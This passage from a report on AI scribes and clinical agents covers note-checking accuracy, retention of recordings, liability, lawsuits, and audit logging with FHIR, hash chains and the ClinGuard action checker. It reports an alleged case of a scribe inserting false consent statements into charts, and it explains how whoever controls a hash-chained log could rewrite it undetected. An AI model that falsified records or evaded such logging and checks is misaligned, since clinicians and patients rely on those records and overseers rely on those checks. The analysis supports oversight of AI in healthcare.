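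Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of notes. The corrected error rate is 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. In 1,000 notes, about 93 would contain an error, and the checker would flag 75 of them, along with 45 of the 907 notes without errors.

The estimated share of notes with an omission changes greatly with a weaker checker. With the single-instruction checker's results on constructed notes (sensitivity 0.369, specificity 0.938), the same 12% flag rate would mean that about 19% of notes had an omission. With its results on commercial scribe notes (sensitivity 0.851, specificity 0.558), the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible. At that specificity, the checker should flag about 44% of notes even if none had an omission, so a 12% flag rate would mean that those values do not fit the clinic's notes.

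A weak checker also magnifies sampling error. In a sample of 500 notes, a 12% flag rate has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points. Correcting for the checker's errors widens the margin to 3.8 points for the checker in the first example and to about 9 points for one with a sensitivity of 0.369 and a specificity of 0.938. Uncertainty about the sensitivity and specificity would widen it further. A clinic should therefore estimate both values locally by having clinicians check random samples of flagged and unflagged notes. The unflagged notes are needed to estimate how many errors the checker misses.

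### Billing review

Hospitals already employ people to check that notes justify the bills. UTHealth Houston's *Trust, But Verify!* lists five warning signs for notes drafted by AI: the notes are much longer than before, the same wording appears in different visits, they contain findings that nobody discussed, they contradict themselves, and the clinic bills more visits at higher-paid levels. A reviewer can look for most of these using only notes and billing data, but needs a recording or transcript to check whether anyone discussed a finding.

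In one of the guidance's examples, the history records worsening breathlessness but the assessment records improving symptoms, a contradiction any careful reader could catch. In another, the note describes a heart examination that never happened, which could support a higher charge than the visit justified. A companion page, UTHealth Houston's *Ambient Documentation*, suggests concentrating on services such as critical care and behavioural health, where notes need the clinician's individual judgment. It also advises checking that notes do not state that a scribe was used when the patient had declined one.

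Higher-paid codes may become more common because the scribe records work that doctors used to leave out of their notes, or because the notes describe work that nobody did. In the Wisconsin trial, diagnoses matched the notes better, but this does not rule out the second explanation because the coders did not compare the notes with the visits.

AI scribes can also reduce what a hospital is paid. Smith and Judeh describe an invented patient with a blood clot in the lung, whose emergency note is shortened to "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation." Her low oxygen level, fast heart rate and recent long flight are still scattered through the chart. But the short note no longer conveys how ill she was, so the hospital's reviewers may never select her case. A billing review limited to long notes and high charges would miss it too.

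### Auditing care from stored transcripts

All of the methods described so far test the note or the bill. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing the care itself, using the transcripts that AI scribes already produce. Reviewers would compare these conversations between doctors and patients with clinical guidelines, for example to check whether a surgeon had discussed non-invasive options.

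Under the proposal, vendors would supply time-stamped transcripts that identify each speaker, and would report error rates by language and population. Clinics would delete the audio after a short period disclosed to patients, and keep the transcripts under codes instead of names. A committee independent of the doctors' managers would review a random sample, stratified by clinical risk, and all predefined types of serious event. The committee would judge each visit by the guideline in force that day. Doctors could contest the findings, and reviewers could answer "insufficient information" instead of passing or failing a case.

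A reasonable criterion would be that when a patient on an ACE inhibitor reports a persistent dry cough, the doctor considers the drug as a cause. The lisinopril visit would probably fail, because the transcript contains the patient's remark about the cough and no response to it. But if the committee reviews 100 of the clinic's 20,000 visits at random, it has a one in 200 chance of selecting this one. After the fall, the committee could look for this visit specifically, provided the clinic still had the transcript and could link the code back to the patient.

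Deleting the audio also makes some transcription errors impossible to correct, such as "cough" transcribed as "cuff" while the doctor was fitting the blood-pressure cuff. Even an accurate transcript contains only the reasoning that the doctor spoke aloud, so a doctor who silently considered the drug and ruled it out looks the same as one who never thought of it. Misrai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present the scheme as a policy to test. Their pilot study has not yet been peer reviewed.

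### Checking the record before the bill goes out

Many US hospitals review inpatient records after coding and before billing, and ask doctors to clarify unclear entries. Smith and Judeh, whose affiliations include the company Accuity, want to extend this review to everything AI has done to the record. By then, AI drafts, summaries and coding suggestions have already influenced the record, but staff can often still find the original evidence and make corrections.

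Under one scheme for auditing AI-written notes, physicians set the rules for acceptable use, and reviewers can see the evidence behind each statement. The hospital tracks changes to models, prompts and templates. Staff monitor error rates in samples of records, and if errors exceed a preset limit, the hospital investigates, restricts the tool or pauses it. The hospital also keeps drafts, edits and signatures so that others can reconstruct what happened.

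One proposed measure is the unsupported-statement rate, the number of unsupported statements divided by the number that reviewers could classify as supported or unsupported. Indeterminate statements are reported separately. If reviewers classify 180 statements as supported, 6 as unsupported and 14 as indeterminate, the rate is 6/186, or 3.2%, but it would be 20/200, or 10%, if all 14 indeterminate statements were unsupported. The measure does not count omissions, for which Smith and Judeh propose a separate rate.

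One proposed way to judge a pilot is to look first for a rise in justified queries to doctors, then for fewer corrections and refused claims after billing. More queries could mean that reviewers are finding real problems, but a hospital could also raise the number by searching harder for diagnoses that increase its payments. Corrections and refused claims are a better test, although an insurer can pay a claim based on an inaccurate note. Under this proposal, the effort would be better spent elsewhere if neither measure changed.

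Nobody has yet shown that the scheme improves records, and it would not have covered the lisinopril visit because it is meant for complex hospital stays. The proposal accepts that testing the software beforehand and auditing a sample afterwards may be enough for simpler care. A review before billing would also have come too late to stop the renewal, which went out on the day of the visit.

### Privacy, cost and surveillance

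A transcript can contain remarks about family, work or money that no doctor would have put in a note. European law treats the transcript as health data, and Misrai and colleagues expect that recording for audit will often require explicit consent. They would let patients refuse without any effect on their care, and leave recording off where valid consent is impossible. Replacing names with codes gives limited protection, because the conversation may still reveal who the patient is. A clinic that only wants an error rate can reduce the privacy risk by drawing a few hundred visits at random, checking them while the audio still exists and then deleting it. But a clinic that wants to be able to reconstruct any patient's visit has to keep files for every visit.

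Running the checker is cheap compared with paying people to follow up its flags. At the prices Fox and colleagues measured, checking 20,000 notes would cost about $920 with the single-instruction method and $9,000 with separate steps. If the single-instruction checker flagged 6.2% of the notes by mistake, people would have 1,240 false alarms to examine, which would take about 200 hours at ten minutes each. Ten minutes may be too low an estimate, because VeriFact's clinicians spent 1,618 hours on nearly 40,000 judgments, or about 2.4 minutes per statement. At that rate, ten minutes would cover about four statements, although the clinicians searched whole hospital records rather than one conversation. Smith and Judeh argue that hospitals already pay for poor records through corrections and refused claims, but they acknowledge that nobody has established whether poor records or checking them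 costs more.

Doctors may object most to surveillance. Misrai and colleagues warn that fear of later scrutiny could lead doctors to choose their words for the transcript rather than the patient. They propose keeping audits meant for learning separate from discipline, and they note that the EU's AI Act would probably classify a tool that employers use to evaluate clinicians as high-risk. Even if a hospital promises this separation, a transcript may still be used in a lawsuit, and the rules on that vary by country. The objection is weaker for audits of the AI scribe itself, because a hospital can report errors by product, template and software version without naming the doctors.

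### Which methods would have found the cough

In the lisinopril case, the draft and the signed note both omit the cough and state that the patient tolerates the drug well. We assume that the clinic still has every file.

| Method | Would it have found the missing cough? |
|---|---|
| Checking each statement in the note against the transcript | No. The patient did say that the tablets were fine |
| Checking each fact in the transcript against the note | Yes, if the auditor counts a passing remark as a fact the note needed |
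| PDQI-9 | Unlikely. The note is clear and well organised |
| Source links | No. The cough has no sentence to link |
| Comparing the draft with the signed note | No. The cough is missing from both |
| VeriFact | No. It does not look for omissions |
| A second model that judges the whole note | Unlikely. Such models rarely separate incomplete notes from complete ones |
| A second model that lists the facts first | Possibly, if it treats the cough as important enough |
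| Billing review | No. The bill matches the note |
| Clinical audit of transcripts | Yes, if reviewers select this visit |

The model that lists the facts first flags a note only when a critical fact is missing, so the result depends on how it grades the cough. It might not grade a mild cough as critical if the patient blames it on dust. When Fox and colleagues widened the rule to include less serious facts, this method caught 59.0% of notes with an omission but also flagged 35.7% of complete ones.

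A clinic could instead have a checker look for a cough in the transcript, and then in the note, for every patient taking an ACE inhibitor. Giving the model a specific fact to look for improved detection in the experiments, and it should produce fewer false alarms than a search for anything missing. The check would find only side effects that someone had thought to list, but cough is an obvious one for lisinopril. If the clinic ran it within a few days of the visit, the doctor could still call the patient and change the drug.

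## Responsibility for a signed note, and which recordings and drafts are kept

Most methods that could have found the missing cough require the transcript or the recording, which many vendors and clinics delete within weeks. The signed note stays in the record for years, under the name of a doctor who has declared it accurate. Official guidance generally holds that doctor responsible for the note, even if software wrote all of it.

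### The rule that the signer answers

*Regulating the drafting fiction* compares 74 official documents, 13 of which deal directly with AI scribes or AI-written notes. Their strongest point of agreement is that a scribe's output remains a draft until a clinician has reviewed it. For example, the Australasian Institute of Digital Health tells clinicians that the scribe is "not responsible for the notes" and that they must confirm the information is "true, accurate, and complete". Medical regulators reach the same result by applying older professional duties. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Manitoba requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters a patient's record.

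NHS England's guidance of April 2025 also relies on clinicians to check the notes, and warns that they may come to trust the software too easily. But it requires a hospital that adopts a scribe to assign a Clinical Safety Officer, prepare a safety case and hazard log, assess the risks to patients' data and monitor the product. A hospital that skipped these steps would be responsible for that failure, whoever signed the note.

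The American law firm Thompson Coburn gives similar advice. Its *Compliance considerations and practical guidance for deploying AI scribes in healthcare* tells providers that they remain accountable for an accurate and complete record and must verify everything the scribe writes. Rhode Island requires a review of the note as well as notice to the patient, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*.

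Authorities disagree more about labels. Shared Health Manitoba wants AI-generated notes to carry words such as "Generated by" and the scribe's name, so a later reader can see that software wrote the text, though not which version. Ontario's privacy commissioner wants the software to flag text that nobody has reviewed and block its disclosure until someone has. California requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages to patients, but only if no clinician has read them. If a nurse reads a software-drafted reply before sending it, the patient need not be told that software wrote it.

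### Arguments for and against the rule

The doctor was in the room, so she can compare the draft with what she saw and heard, which the vendor cannot do. Holding her responsible also gives patients, insurers and courts one identifiable person to ask. If she could blame the scribe for errors in a note she had signed, she would have less reason to read the draft. In the lisinopril case, the decision to renew the drug was hers, whatever the note contained.

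Even a doctor who was present may be unable to check the note. She may sign it hours and many patients later, and reviewers miss errors even when they are looking for them. Without access to the recording, she can only compare the note with her memory. *Regulating the drafting fiction* found that official documents agree that clinicians must check AI text but specify little about how they should do it or how much time they should have. The title refers to treating AI text as provisional until a clinician signs it. This may do less to govern the software than to make clinicians answerable for errors it helped create. A single author coded and interpreted the documents, so others might read them more generously.

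The vendor also controls much of what causes the errors. When a health technology centre in South West England tested several scribes, it found errors in the summaries from every product. Accuracy was "not consistent over time" because suppliers regularly updated their algorithms. A doctor who has learned to watch for one kind of mistake may therefore miss a different kind after an update.

Some clinicians fear becoming "liability sinks", people who take the blame for failures they could not control. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* analysed physicians' questions to the Canadian Medical Protective Association and found support for this concern.

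A doctor who cannot check AI-written notes properly could write her own, but how free she is to do so depends on her employer. Los Angeles Times' *Your mental health provider might be secretly tracking sessions with AI* (2026) reports on Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker and union steward at Kaiser Permanente. She has described managers recommending the AI scribe Abridge to colleagues who faced investigation over late notes, which she calls coercive. She has chosen not to use Abridge herself, so at least some staff can refuse.

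The doctor who signs a note need not be the only one responsible for it. The hospital could be held responsible for the product it chose and the time it allowed for review, and the vendor for an update that made omissions more common. But showing that either was at fault requires the draft, the transcript and the software version. If nobody has kept them, the doctor is likely to be blamed by default, because hers is the only name on the note.

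### Which files belong to the medical record

The vendor holds the audio, transcript, draft and metadata about the visit, according to Physicians Practice (2026). It may also hold the prompts given to the language model and confidence scores, which estimate how likely the software's output is to be right.

Two lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, a firm that advises health systems, have suggested where to draw the boundary. James Flynn asks whether an AI output materially informed or documented a clinical decision. Alaap Shah sorts the material into three groups:

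- Text that a clinician has reviewed belongs in the medical record.
- Drafts and advisory text fall under the hospital's retention policy, which decides how long to keep them.
- System logs and confidence scores go into separate technical files.

The signed note clearly belongs in the record under either approach. Flynn thinks prompts and confidence scores may be useful for audits even if they don't belong beside the note. Recordings and transcripts are harder to classify, because they document the conversation behind the decision but the doctor may never have looked at them. Flynn's test could also make a chart summary part of the record if the doctor read it before deciding, which would be a reason to save it.

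Both lawyers want excess AI material kept out of the note. Flynn argues that "excess AI artifacts muddy that narrative" and warns that keeping too much creates its own legal risk in court. His advice is sound for a hospital defending a lawsuit, but a reviewer looking for the cough would need the material he would leave out. Shah's separate repository would serve both the hospital and the reviewer, provided the hospital kept it long enough.

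HIPAA gives patients rights to see and amend their "designated record set", and Thompson Coburn advises providers to state in their policies whether that set includes recordings and draft transcripts. If the transcript is included, the lisinopril patient could request it, find her remark about the cough and ask the clinic to correct the note. Otherwise, she might receive only the note, with its statement that she tolerates the drug well.

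Leaving a file out of the official record does not prevent a court from obtaining it. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* notes that recordings and transcripts could be requested in a complaint or malpractice case, and describes their status relative to the formal record as unresolved.

### How long vendors and clinics keep the files

The legal scholars Sara Gerke and David Simon compared how vendors retain audio, transcripts and notes. They found wide differences and no common standard, according to Misrai and colleagues.

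Retention periods vary widely between organisations. Commure's *Data retention policy* sets a six-year retention period for recordings, transcripts and the clinical text its scribe generates. When a user deletes a session, it disappears from view, but the company keeps the files in encrypted storage for the rest of the six years, and authorised staff can open them for legal and audit purposes. UCLA Health keeps the audio and transcript for 14 days, according to The Star's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), which describes deletion within a few weeks or months as typical. Commure attributes its six years to data retention regulations, so the two organisations either have different obligations or interpret them differently.

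Some products let the customer choose how long to keep recordings. Under Athelas' *Scribe retention policy*, a clinic enters a number of days, with a minimum of one, and every night the system permanently deletes recordings, transcripts and related material older than that. If the clinic leaves the field empty, the system deletes nothing, so years of recordings could build up without the clinic having decided to keep them.

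Most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final, according to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Many never receive the audio. They reportedly delete transcripts mainly because they fear malpractice suits. The doctor has time to edit the note, but the transcript is gone before a lawyer would usually file a claim. This account rests on conversations among colleagues and discussions in research and legal networks, because institutions have not published their policies. *Virtual Scribing*, guidance from the malpractice insurer COPIC, is consistent with it and mentions having a policy to erase the scribe's work product.

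Clinicians may not know what happens to the recordings either. Several Kaiser providers told reporters that the consent process does not explain where recordings are stored, for how long, or who can open them, and that they had asked but received no answer. In a Doximity survey of 3,151 physicians, cited by PYMNTS, nearly half described their institution's AI policies as "still evolving".

### Deleting the files or keeping them

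The privacy argument for deletion is strong. Abridge alone supports about 100 million clinical conversations a year, and a stored conversation may include relatives and friends who never agreed to be recorded. In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, Gerke and Simon (2025) add that removing names does not make a recording anonymous, because the voice can identify the patient. A clinic could destroy the audio and keep only a transcript without identifying details. But if nobody had checked the transcript against the audio first, doctors would have to rely on memory to find its errors.

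Hospitals also fear the legal risk of a transcript that contradicts the signed note. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* acknowledges this risk but warns that deleting the transcript can erase the patient's own account, which the paper says scribes should preserve.

In the lisinopril case, the recording would help the doctor by showing that the software left out the cough, which supports a claim against the vendor, but it would hurt her by showing that the patient had told her about it. She would be in a stronger position with only the signed note, which records that the patient tolerated the drug well. If the patient had never mentioned a cough but sincerely remembered doing so after the fall, the recording would clear the doctor, and deleting it would leave her word against the patient's. Misrai and colleagues similarly say that transcripts can help a clinician in court by showing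 that her reasoning followed the guidelines, though not in every dispute. A hospital that deletes everything does so before it knows which kind of dispute it will face.

The main options differ in how much they expose and in what would remain after the lisinopril patient's fall, months after the visit.

| Option | Privacy and legal exposure | What remains after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Delete on signing | Lowest | The signed note and the audit log |
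| Keep everything for 14 days | Low | The same, unless someone raised a concern within two weeks and saved the files |
| Keep everything for six years | Highest | The recording, transcript and draft |
| Delete the audio early, keep transcripts under codes | Moderate | The transcript, if the clinic still has it and can match it to her |
| Keep a random 1% of visits | Low overall, but high for the patients selected | A 1 in 100 chance that the files exist |

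If a clinic deletes the recording and draft when the clinician signs the note, an auditor has nothing to compare with the note. Keeping everything for two weeks would let the clinic count errors and answer a patient who reads her note online and complains at once, but it would help little with injuries that appear later. Keeping a random sample, for however long, would also help little with those injuries, because the harmed patient will probably not be in it. Misrai and colleagues would keep the audio only until the clinician has validated the transcript, or long enough for staff to check a sample. They would keep the coded transcripts for audits, so an auditor could still find the patient's remark about the cough.

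A clinic could also keep the draft and edit history for longer than the audio. These records reveal less about the patient's private life than a full conversation does, but in the lisinopril case they could not show whether the patient had mentioned the cough. Only a transcript or recording could show that, and if the harm took months to appear, the clinic would need to have kept it for at least that long.

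### What a court could ask for

Lawyers in malpractice cases can compare the times in the EHR's audit log with the note and with what the doctor remembers. They can check, for example, whether the doctor opened a test result before sending a patient home, or whether someone changed the note after the injury.

With an AI-written note, the log could also show how long the doctor had the draft open. Suppose she opened it at 10:12 and signed it at 10:13. The patient's lawyer would argue that she barely read it, and her own lawyer would answer that a minute is enough to read four short sentences. The log cannot settle the dispute because it records only what was on the screen.

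The hospital's log also covers only its own system. To find out where the cough was lost, a court would need the vendor's files on the visit, from the recording to the original draft, along with the software version and the vendor's logs. If the files had been deleted, it could ask for the retention policy and proof of when they were deleted. In the United States, a party that expects a lawsuit generally has to stop deleting relevant files, but a clinic has no reason to expect a lawsuit two weeks after a routine blood-pressure visit.

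As of late November 2026, no court appears to have decided who is liable for harm caused by an error in an AI-written note, and no settlement of such a case seems to be public. The lawsuits reported so far concern consent and privacy.

### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

The case most relevant to the reliability of notes is a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system. The plaintiff, Jose Saucedo, alleges that a Sharp clinic used Abridge to record his July 2025 appointment without telling him. He says he found out only when he read his notes (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*).

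The complaint also alleges that Abridge automatically inserted statements into patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", even when neither had happened. It estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, and it seeks damages, corrections to the records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. According to the complaint, the clinic apologised to Saucedo, acknowledged the recording and told him that the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month before deletion.

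None of this has been proved. Sharp declined to discuss the pending case. In January 2026, ICT&health's *Rechtszaak VS over mogelijke privacy schending AI-verslaglegging* reported that Sharp said it always puts patient safety and privacy first. The same article notes that Abridge's website advises clinicians to ask for consent and offers sample wording. There was no public report of a ruling or settlement by late November 2026, but the case may no longer be open.

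If the allegation is true, clinicians signed notes containing a false statement about something they were supposed to have done themselves. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* calls this kind of error "hallucinated compliance", meaning that standard passages appear in a note although nobody discussed or did what they describe. The inserted words might have come from a fixed template or from a language model, and finding out would require the draft and the template. A recording with no request for consent would support Saucedo but would not prove the allegation, because a doctor may ask before switching on the microphone.

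### Other lawsuits over recordings

Patients have since brought similar claims elsewhere, all of them still allegations:

- Three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in California on 8 April 2026. They allege that they received no clear notice that Abridge would record their visits and send the conversations outside the clinic, according to Hughes, in *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*.
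- A patient of Allegheny Health Network brought a proposed class action in Pennsylvania state court, which Ferrarin (2026), in *Highmark Health Network Hit With Suit Over AI Recording Use*, reported on 4 November. In this case the network allegedly did tell patients about the AI tool, but not that Abridge would receive their conversations and could keep them for commercial purposes, according to National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room*.
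- A mother sued Dayton Children's Hospital in federal court in Ohio on 20 November 2026. She alleges that the vendor kept recordings or transcripts of her children's visits and used data from the visits to improve its models, according to National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI*.

These plaintiffs rely mainly on wiretapping, privacy and confidentiality laws. Gerke and Simon explain that ordinary informed consent law would probably not help them, because it covers the risks of treatments and procedures, and a scribe is neither. They also describe a chiropractor who was convicted under the Federal Wiretap Act. His patients had signed forms consenting to recording for medical purposes, but he used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment. A line in a note stating that the patient "consented" therefore does not show what the patient consented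 to.

The nearest ruling so far concerns Otter, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them. On 13 August 2026, a federal court in California allowed several wiretapping and privacy claims against the company to proceed, according to National Law Review's *INVITED PARTICIPANT OR THIRD-PARTY EAVESDROPPER?*. Otter argued that it was only the meeting host's recording tool. A provider that acts only as an extension of its client does not count as an eavesdropper, but the court rejected Otter's argument because the company allegedly keeps the recordings and uses them to train its own models. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true, and Otter is not a clinical scribe. Still, the reasoning gives a hospital that wants to keep recordings for audits a good reason to prohibit the vendor by contract from using them for anything else.

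## From 2025, AI agents act in the record system: what they must log

A doctor can read an AI scribe's draft before signing it, but an AI agent can look up a patient's blood pressure, apply the clinic's rules for renewing lisinopril and send the prescription to the pharmacy, with or without a person's approval. Someone reviewing the renewal would depend on what the agent's software recorded at each step.

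### What agents do in health systems today

Most AI tools in clinics still prepare work for a person to finish. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes current tools as drafting notes, retrieving guidelines and flagging errors, but not coordinating care, such as by sending a referral and following it until the other clinic responds. When software drafts a reply to a patient, a person can still change or discard it.

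A few systems go further. Abridge, a vendor, says its scribe can place spoken orders, but that doesn't show how often doctors use the feature. In 2026, Utah has been piloting software that renews prescriptions.

Many other uses exist only as plans or tests. Wu and colleagues list six kinds of work for their system, including prescription refills and prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. They have built one of the six, which finds nursing facilities for patients leaving hospital, and have run it only on old and synthetic records. Researchers also test agents on benchmarks such as PhysicianBench, which *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites as an evaluation of agents doing tasks in record systems. A high score would show that an agent can complete such tasks under test conditions, but it would not show that any hospital allows the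 agent to do them.

Part of the reason is that EHR vendors, according to Wu and colleagues, broadly let outside software read records through a common interface but restrict write access. Developers may have to negotiate a contract or pass a separate certification before their software can place orders, create tasks or send referrals. An agent that can only read the record can prepare a lisinopril renewal, but someone has to send it.

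### Why the ordinary audit log is not enough

Suppose a clinic gives an AI agent that renews prescriptions a doctor's login. The EHR's audit log then shows her account opening the medication list and sending the renewal 22 seconds later. A reviewer might conclude that she was careless, when she was examining another patient and never saw the request. HIPAA already allows for software users, so the agent could have its own account.

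The reviewer also needs to know whose authority the agent was using. With delegated identity, the agent logs in as itself and presents a permission from the doctor or the clinic. This permission might cover only certain drugs and expire after a set time. The log can then identify both the agent and whoever it represents. But a log entry showing that the agent acted on the doctor's behalf doesn't show that she knew about this patient's renewal.

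One request can also pass through several companies' systems. The pharmacy's message might reach the agent through a prescription network, and the agent might then call a language model, the EHR and a drug-interaction database, each from a different supplier. The suppliers may log the request under different identifiers, and their clocks may differ slightly. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) survey agents in fields such as power grids and vehicles. They observe that outcomes often arise from interactions among models, tools, policies and people rather than from a single decision. To reconstruct such an outcome, a reviewer needs every system to record the same identifier for the renewal.

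Finally, the audit log shows that the agent opened a piece of data, but not how the agent used it. The agent's software may have opened the latest clinic note and then shortened it, or dropped it because the model's input was too long. A stored copy of the exact input shows whether the model received a particular sentence, but a log alone cannot show whether that sentence affected the output.

### The log of one renewal

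Suppose again that the AI scribe left the patient's cough out of the signed note, which says she tolerates lisinopril well. She also called about the cough in March, and the receptionist's record of the call is in a separate message folder. In May the pharmacy requests a renewal, and an agent handles it under a clinic protocol that requires no approval for routine cases. A sufficient log might contain these entries, all with the same renewal identifier.

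| Time | Entry | What the software records |
|---|---|---|
| 16:02:07 | Request | The pharmacy's message in full: lisinopril 10 mg, 90 tablets, no change |
| 16:02:07 | Identity and authority | The agent's own account, acting for the clinic under renewal protocol version 4 |
| 16:02:08 | Versions | The language model and its settings, the instructions, the rule set and the agent software |
| 16:02:09 | Patient data retrieved | Each search and its full result: medication list, allergy list, blood pressure, kidney function and potassium, latest signed note |
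| 16:02:12 | Call to the language model | The complete input, including the note, and the complete reply, which proposes an unchanged renewal |
| 16:02:29 | Rule checks | Recent blood pressure: pass. Recent kidney function and potassium: pass. No side effect in the allergy list or latest note: pass |
| 16:02:30 | Approval | None. Protocol version 4 requires none if all checks pass |
| 16:02:31 | Prescription sent | The exact prescription and the pharmacy's address on the network |
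| 16:02:34 | Reply from the network | Accepted, with a receipt number |
| 16:02:35 | Record updated | The new entry in the medication list and the message to the patient |

A reviewer could reconstruct most of the failure from this log. The agent never searched the message folder, so it didn't have the receptionist's record of the cough. It had the signed note, which recorded that the patient tolerated the drug, so the side-effect check passed. The scribe's omission therefore led to the renewal even though the check worked as the clinic had designed it. The clinic could reduce the risk by having the agent search the message folder too.

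The log must include searches that find nothing and record whether each search ran properly. Otherwise a technical failure looks the same as a search that found no side effects. The log must also say explicitly when nobody approved a renewal, because a blank entry could mean that the software failed to record an approval. If a doctor did approve it, the entry should identify her and show what was on her screen and how long she had it open. These times can suggest that she approved renewals without looking at them closely, for example if she approved 40 in five minutes.

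Answering some of the six questions would still require other evidence. The model's reply may include reasons for the renewal, but these may not be the reasons the renewal was made. The log records that the agent asked nobody for approval, but not whether a nurse was watching its queue or whether the pharmacist had a chance to notice a problem.

### How FHIR can express the log

If every vendor uses its own log format, a reviewer has to learn each one before combining the logs. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is a widely used standard for exchanging health data, published by the standards organisation HL7. It represents each item, such as a prescription or a blood-pressure reading, as a "resource" with defined fields. Two kinds of resource cover most of the renewal log.

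An AuditEvent records an action in a system, when it happened, who took part, which data it involved and whether it succeeded. The agent's search for blood-pressure readings would be one AuditEvent, which can include the search text, and sending the prescription would be another. An AuditEvent can list both the agent and the person or organisation it represents, and mark which one initiated the action.

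A Provenance resource describes where a piece of data came from. The renewal would have one, attached to the new prescription.

| Provenance field | Content for the lisinopril renewal |
|---|---|
| Target | The new prescription |
| Occurred | The date and 16:02:31 |
| Policy | Renewal protocol version 4 |
| Agent | The renewal software, described as a device with its maker and version |
| On behalf of | The clinic |
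| Entity | The pharmacy's request, the signed note, the test results and the instructions given to the model |

The "on behalf of" field lists the clinic here because the clinic's protocol authorised the renewal. If the agent had used the doctor's delegated permission, the field would list the doctor. Provenance needs a target, so if the agent had refused the renewal, there would be no prescription and therefore no Provenance. Only the AuditEvents would record the refusal, which is a good reason to keep both kinds of resource.

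HL7 is also working on a common way to mark AI content. In December, the blog post *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025) announced that a draft guide would soon go to a vote and that developers would test it at an HL7 event in January. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* describes two levels of marking. The simpler is a label, AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), which a system can attach to a whole resource or a single field. The fuller uses Provenance to identify the model, the prompts, the patient data it received and any person who checked the result. In one of the guide's examples, Provenance lists an AI system as author and a human as verifier. Another example, HL7's *Provenance AI generated patient resource*, also links to the policy that authorised the AI to create the record.

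In response to the vote, HL7 made the label mandatory in every case. The draft had only recommended it, because the label could have adverse effects in some uses. HL7 also added a way to record how certain an AI inference was. The label alone does not show whether a clinician reviewed the content, and HL7 has removed the experimental codes it was testing alongside the label, so readers have to check the Provenance for this. The guide does not cover detecting unmarked AI content. If the system that produced a prescription does not attach the label, the guide provides no way to tell that software was involved.

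HL7 does not appear to have published a final version of the guide. Its official page still carried the ballot version, with the status "trial use". A later build, dated 28 October 2026 at the earliest, is labelled "1.0.0 - STU 1" ("standard for trial use"), but HL7 marks it as "not an authorized publication". Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), a software company's programme of demonstrations, lists a "live German ambulatory rollout" in a walkthrough of the guide on 6 August. That suggests the labels have reached some outpatient care, although an event listing does not show how well they work.

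The guide is weaker on agents that call several tools or other agents. HL7 acknowledges that these workflows are complex to capture and suggests attaching a process diagram to the Provenance. A diagram shows the steps an agent should follow, but the reviewer of the lisinopril renewal needs the steps it took, which would have to come from the AuditEvents.

### Tamper-evident logs

A log is poor evidence if its owner can edit it undetected. After the patient's fall, someone at the clinic or the agent company might add the message folder to the list of searches. Developers can make such a change detectable with a hash, a short code computed from text. Even a small change to the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same code.

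In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use a common hash function called SHA-256. If *eₙ* is the content of entry *n* and *hₙ₋₁* is the hash of the previous entry, the new hash is

*hₙ* = SHA-256(*eₙ* together with *hₙ₋₁*)

If someone changes the fourth entry of the renewal log, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fifth. An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch there.

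However, someone who controls the whole log can change the fourth entry and recompute every later hash, leaving no mismatches. Deleting the last few entries also leaves a valid, shorter chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has cut it short, but this is true only if the auditor has outside evidence of where it should end. Wu and colleagues are more careful and require the operator to publish the latest hash regularly to an outside witness, store the log on media that software can write to only once, and give the institution's oversight staff a read-only copy. The logging component also signs each entry to show which component wrote it.

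Even a chain with all of these protections does not show that the log was complete or true when the software wrote it. If the agent searched the message folder, found the cough and never recorded the search, the chain would still be intact. If a faulty program wrote "approved by the doctor" when she had approved nothing, the chain would preserve the false entry. An auditor can catch some of these problems by comparing logs that different organisations control. Every renewal the pharmacy received should have a matching entry in the agent's log, and every search in the agent's log should have a matching access in the EHR's audit log.

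### ClinGuard: checking each action before it happens

ClinGuard, from researchers at Duke University, puts a separate checking program between the agent and the record system. The agent proposes an action but cannot carry it out. The checker applies fixed rules and can approve the proposal, return it for revision, block it or pass it to a person. It goes through five checks in order and stops at the first failure:

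1. The agent has permission to do this and to see the data.
2. Every claim in the proposal points to a source.
3. The action follows the relevant policies and has its prerequisites.
4. The proposal is complete and consistent.
5. A named person is responsible, and anyone who must sign has done so.

For each proposal, ClinGuard writes a decision record of the evidence, the policy versions, the options the agent rejected, the checker's verdict and the outcome. A separate chained entry contains hashes of the patient data, the proposal, the verdict and the action, and a code identifying the exact build of the checker. Together, these cover most of the lisinopril log. A reviewer would still need a stored copy of the patient data, because a hash can reveal that the data doesn't match but cannot restore the original. In the researchers' example, one pointer to the data is a search for the latest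 creatinine result, a measure of kidney function, and the same search months later might return a newer result.

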